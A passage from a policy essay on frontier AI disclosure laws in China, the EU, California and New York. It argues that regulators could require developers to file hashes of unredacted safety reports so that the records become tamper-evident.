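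| China | Algorithm and generative AI filings | While the service runs | Short entries public, assessments with the regulator | No | 100,000 yuan for algorithm filings |

None of these texts requires inclusion or consistency proofs, an independent log or a public append-only record. The EU database and China's registry are public, but their operators can change them. Under the American laws, most of the underlying records stay on the developer's servers.

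Lawmakers and their advisers have explained why they chose disclosure over detailed rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, recommends a "trust but verify" approach that limits material risks without holding back innovation. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency and is much narrower than the vetoed bill. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also faced lobbying from the technology industry, after which they weakened the bill.

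These are reasonable arguments against telling developers how to test a model, but they hardly apply to tamper-evident records. Requiring developers to file one hash a day with a state office wouldn't prescribe any test, would cost almost nothing and wouldn't go out of date as models improved. Secrecy is also a weak objection, since a salted hash reveals no trade secrets.

The better argument for the present laws is that they address false statements, which a log can't. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. A prosecutor can ask a court to fine a company that published a false test result. But to win, the prosecutor needs evidence of what the company knew at the time, and that evidence is in records the company was free to edit.

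New York could close part of this gap without a new law. RAISE lets its office adopt further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers send it their safety frameworks. The office might ask developers for a hash of each unredacted report on the day they publish the redacted version. If an investigator requested the original four years later, the office could quickly check the document provided against the hash. A developer's lawyers might dispute whether a hash counts as reporting, and the rule still wouldn't cover a waiver that nobody had filed.
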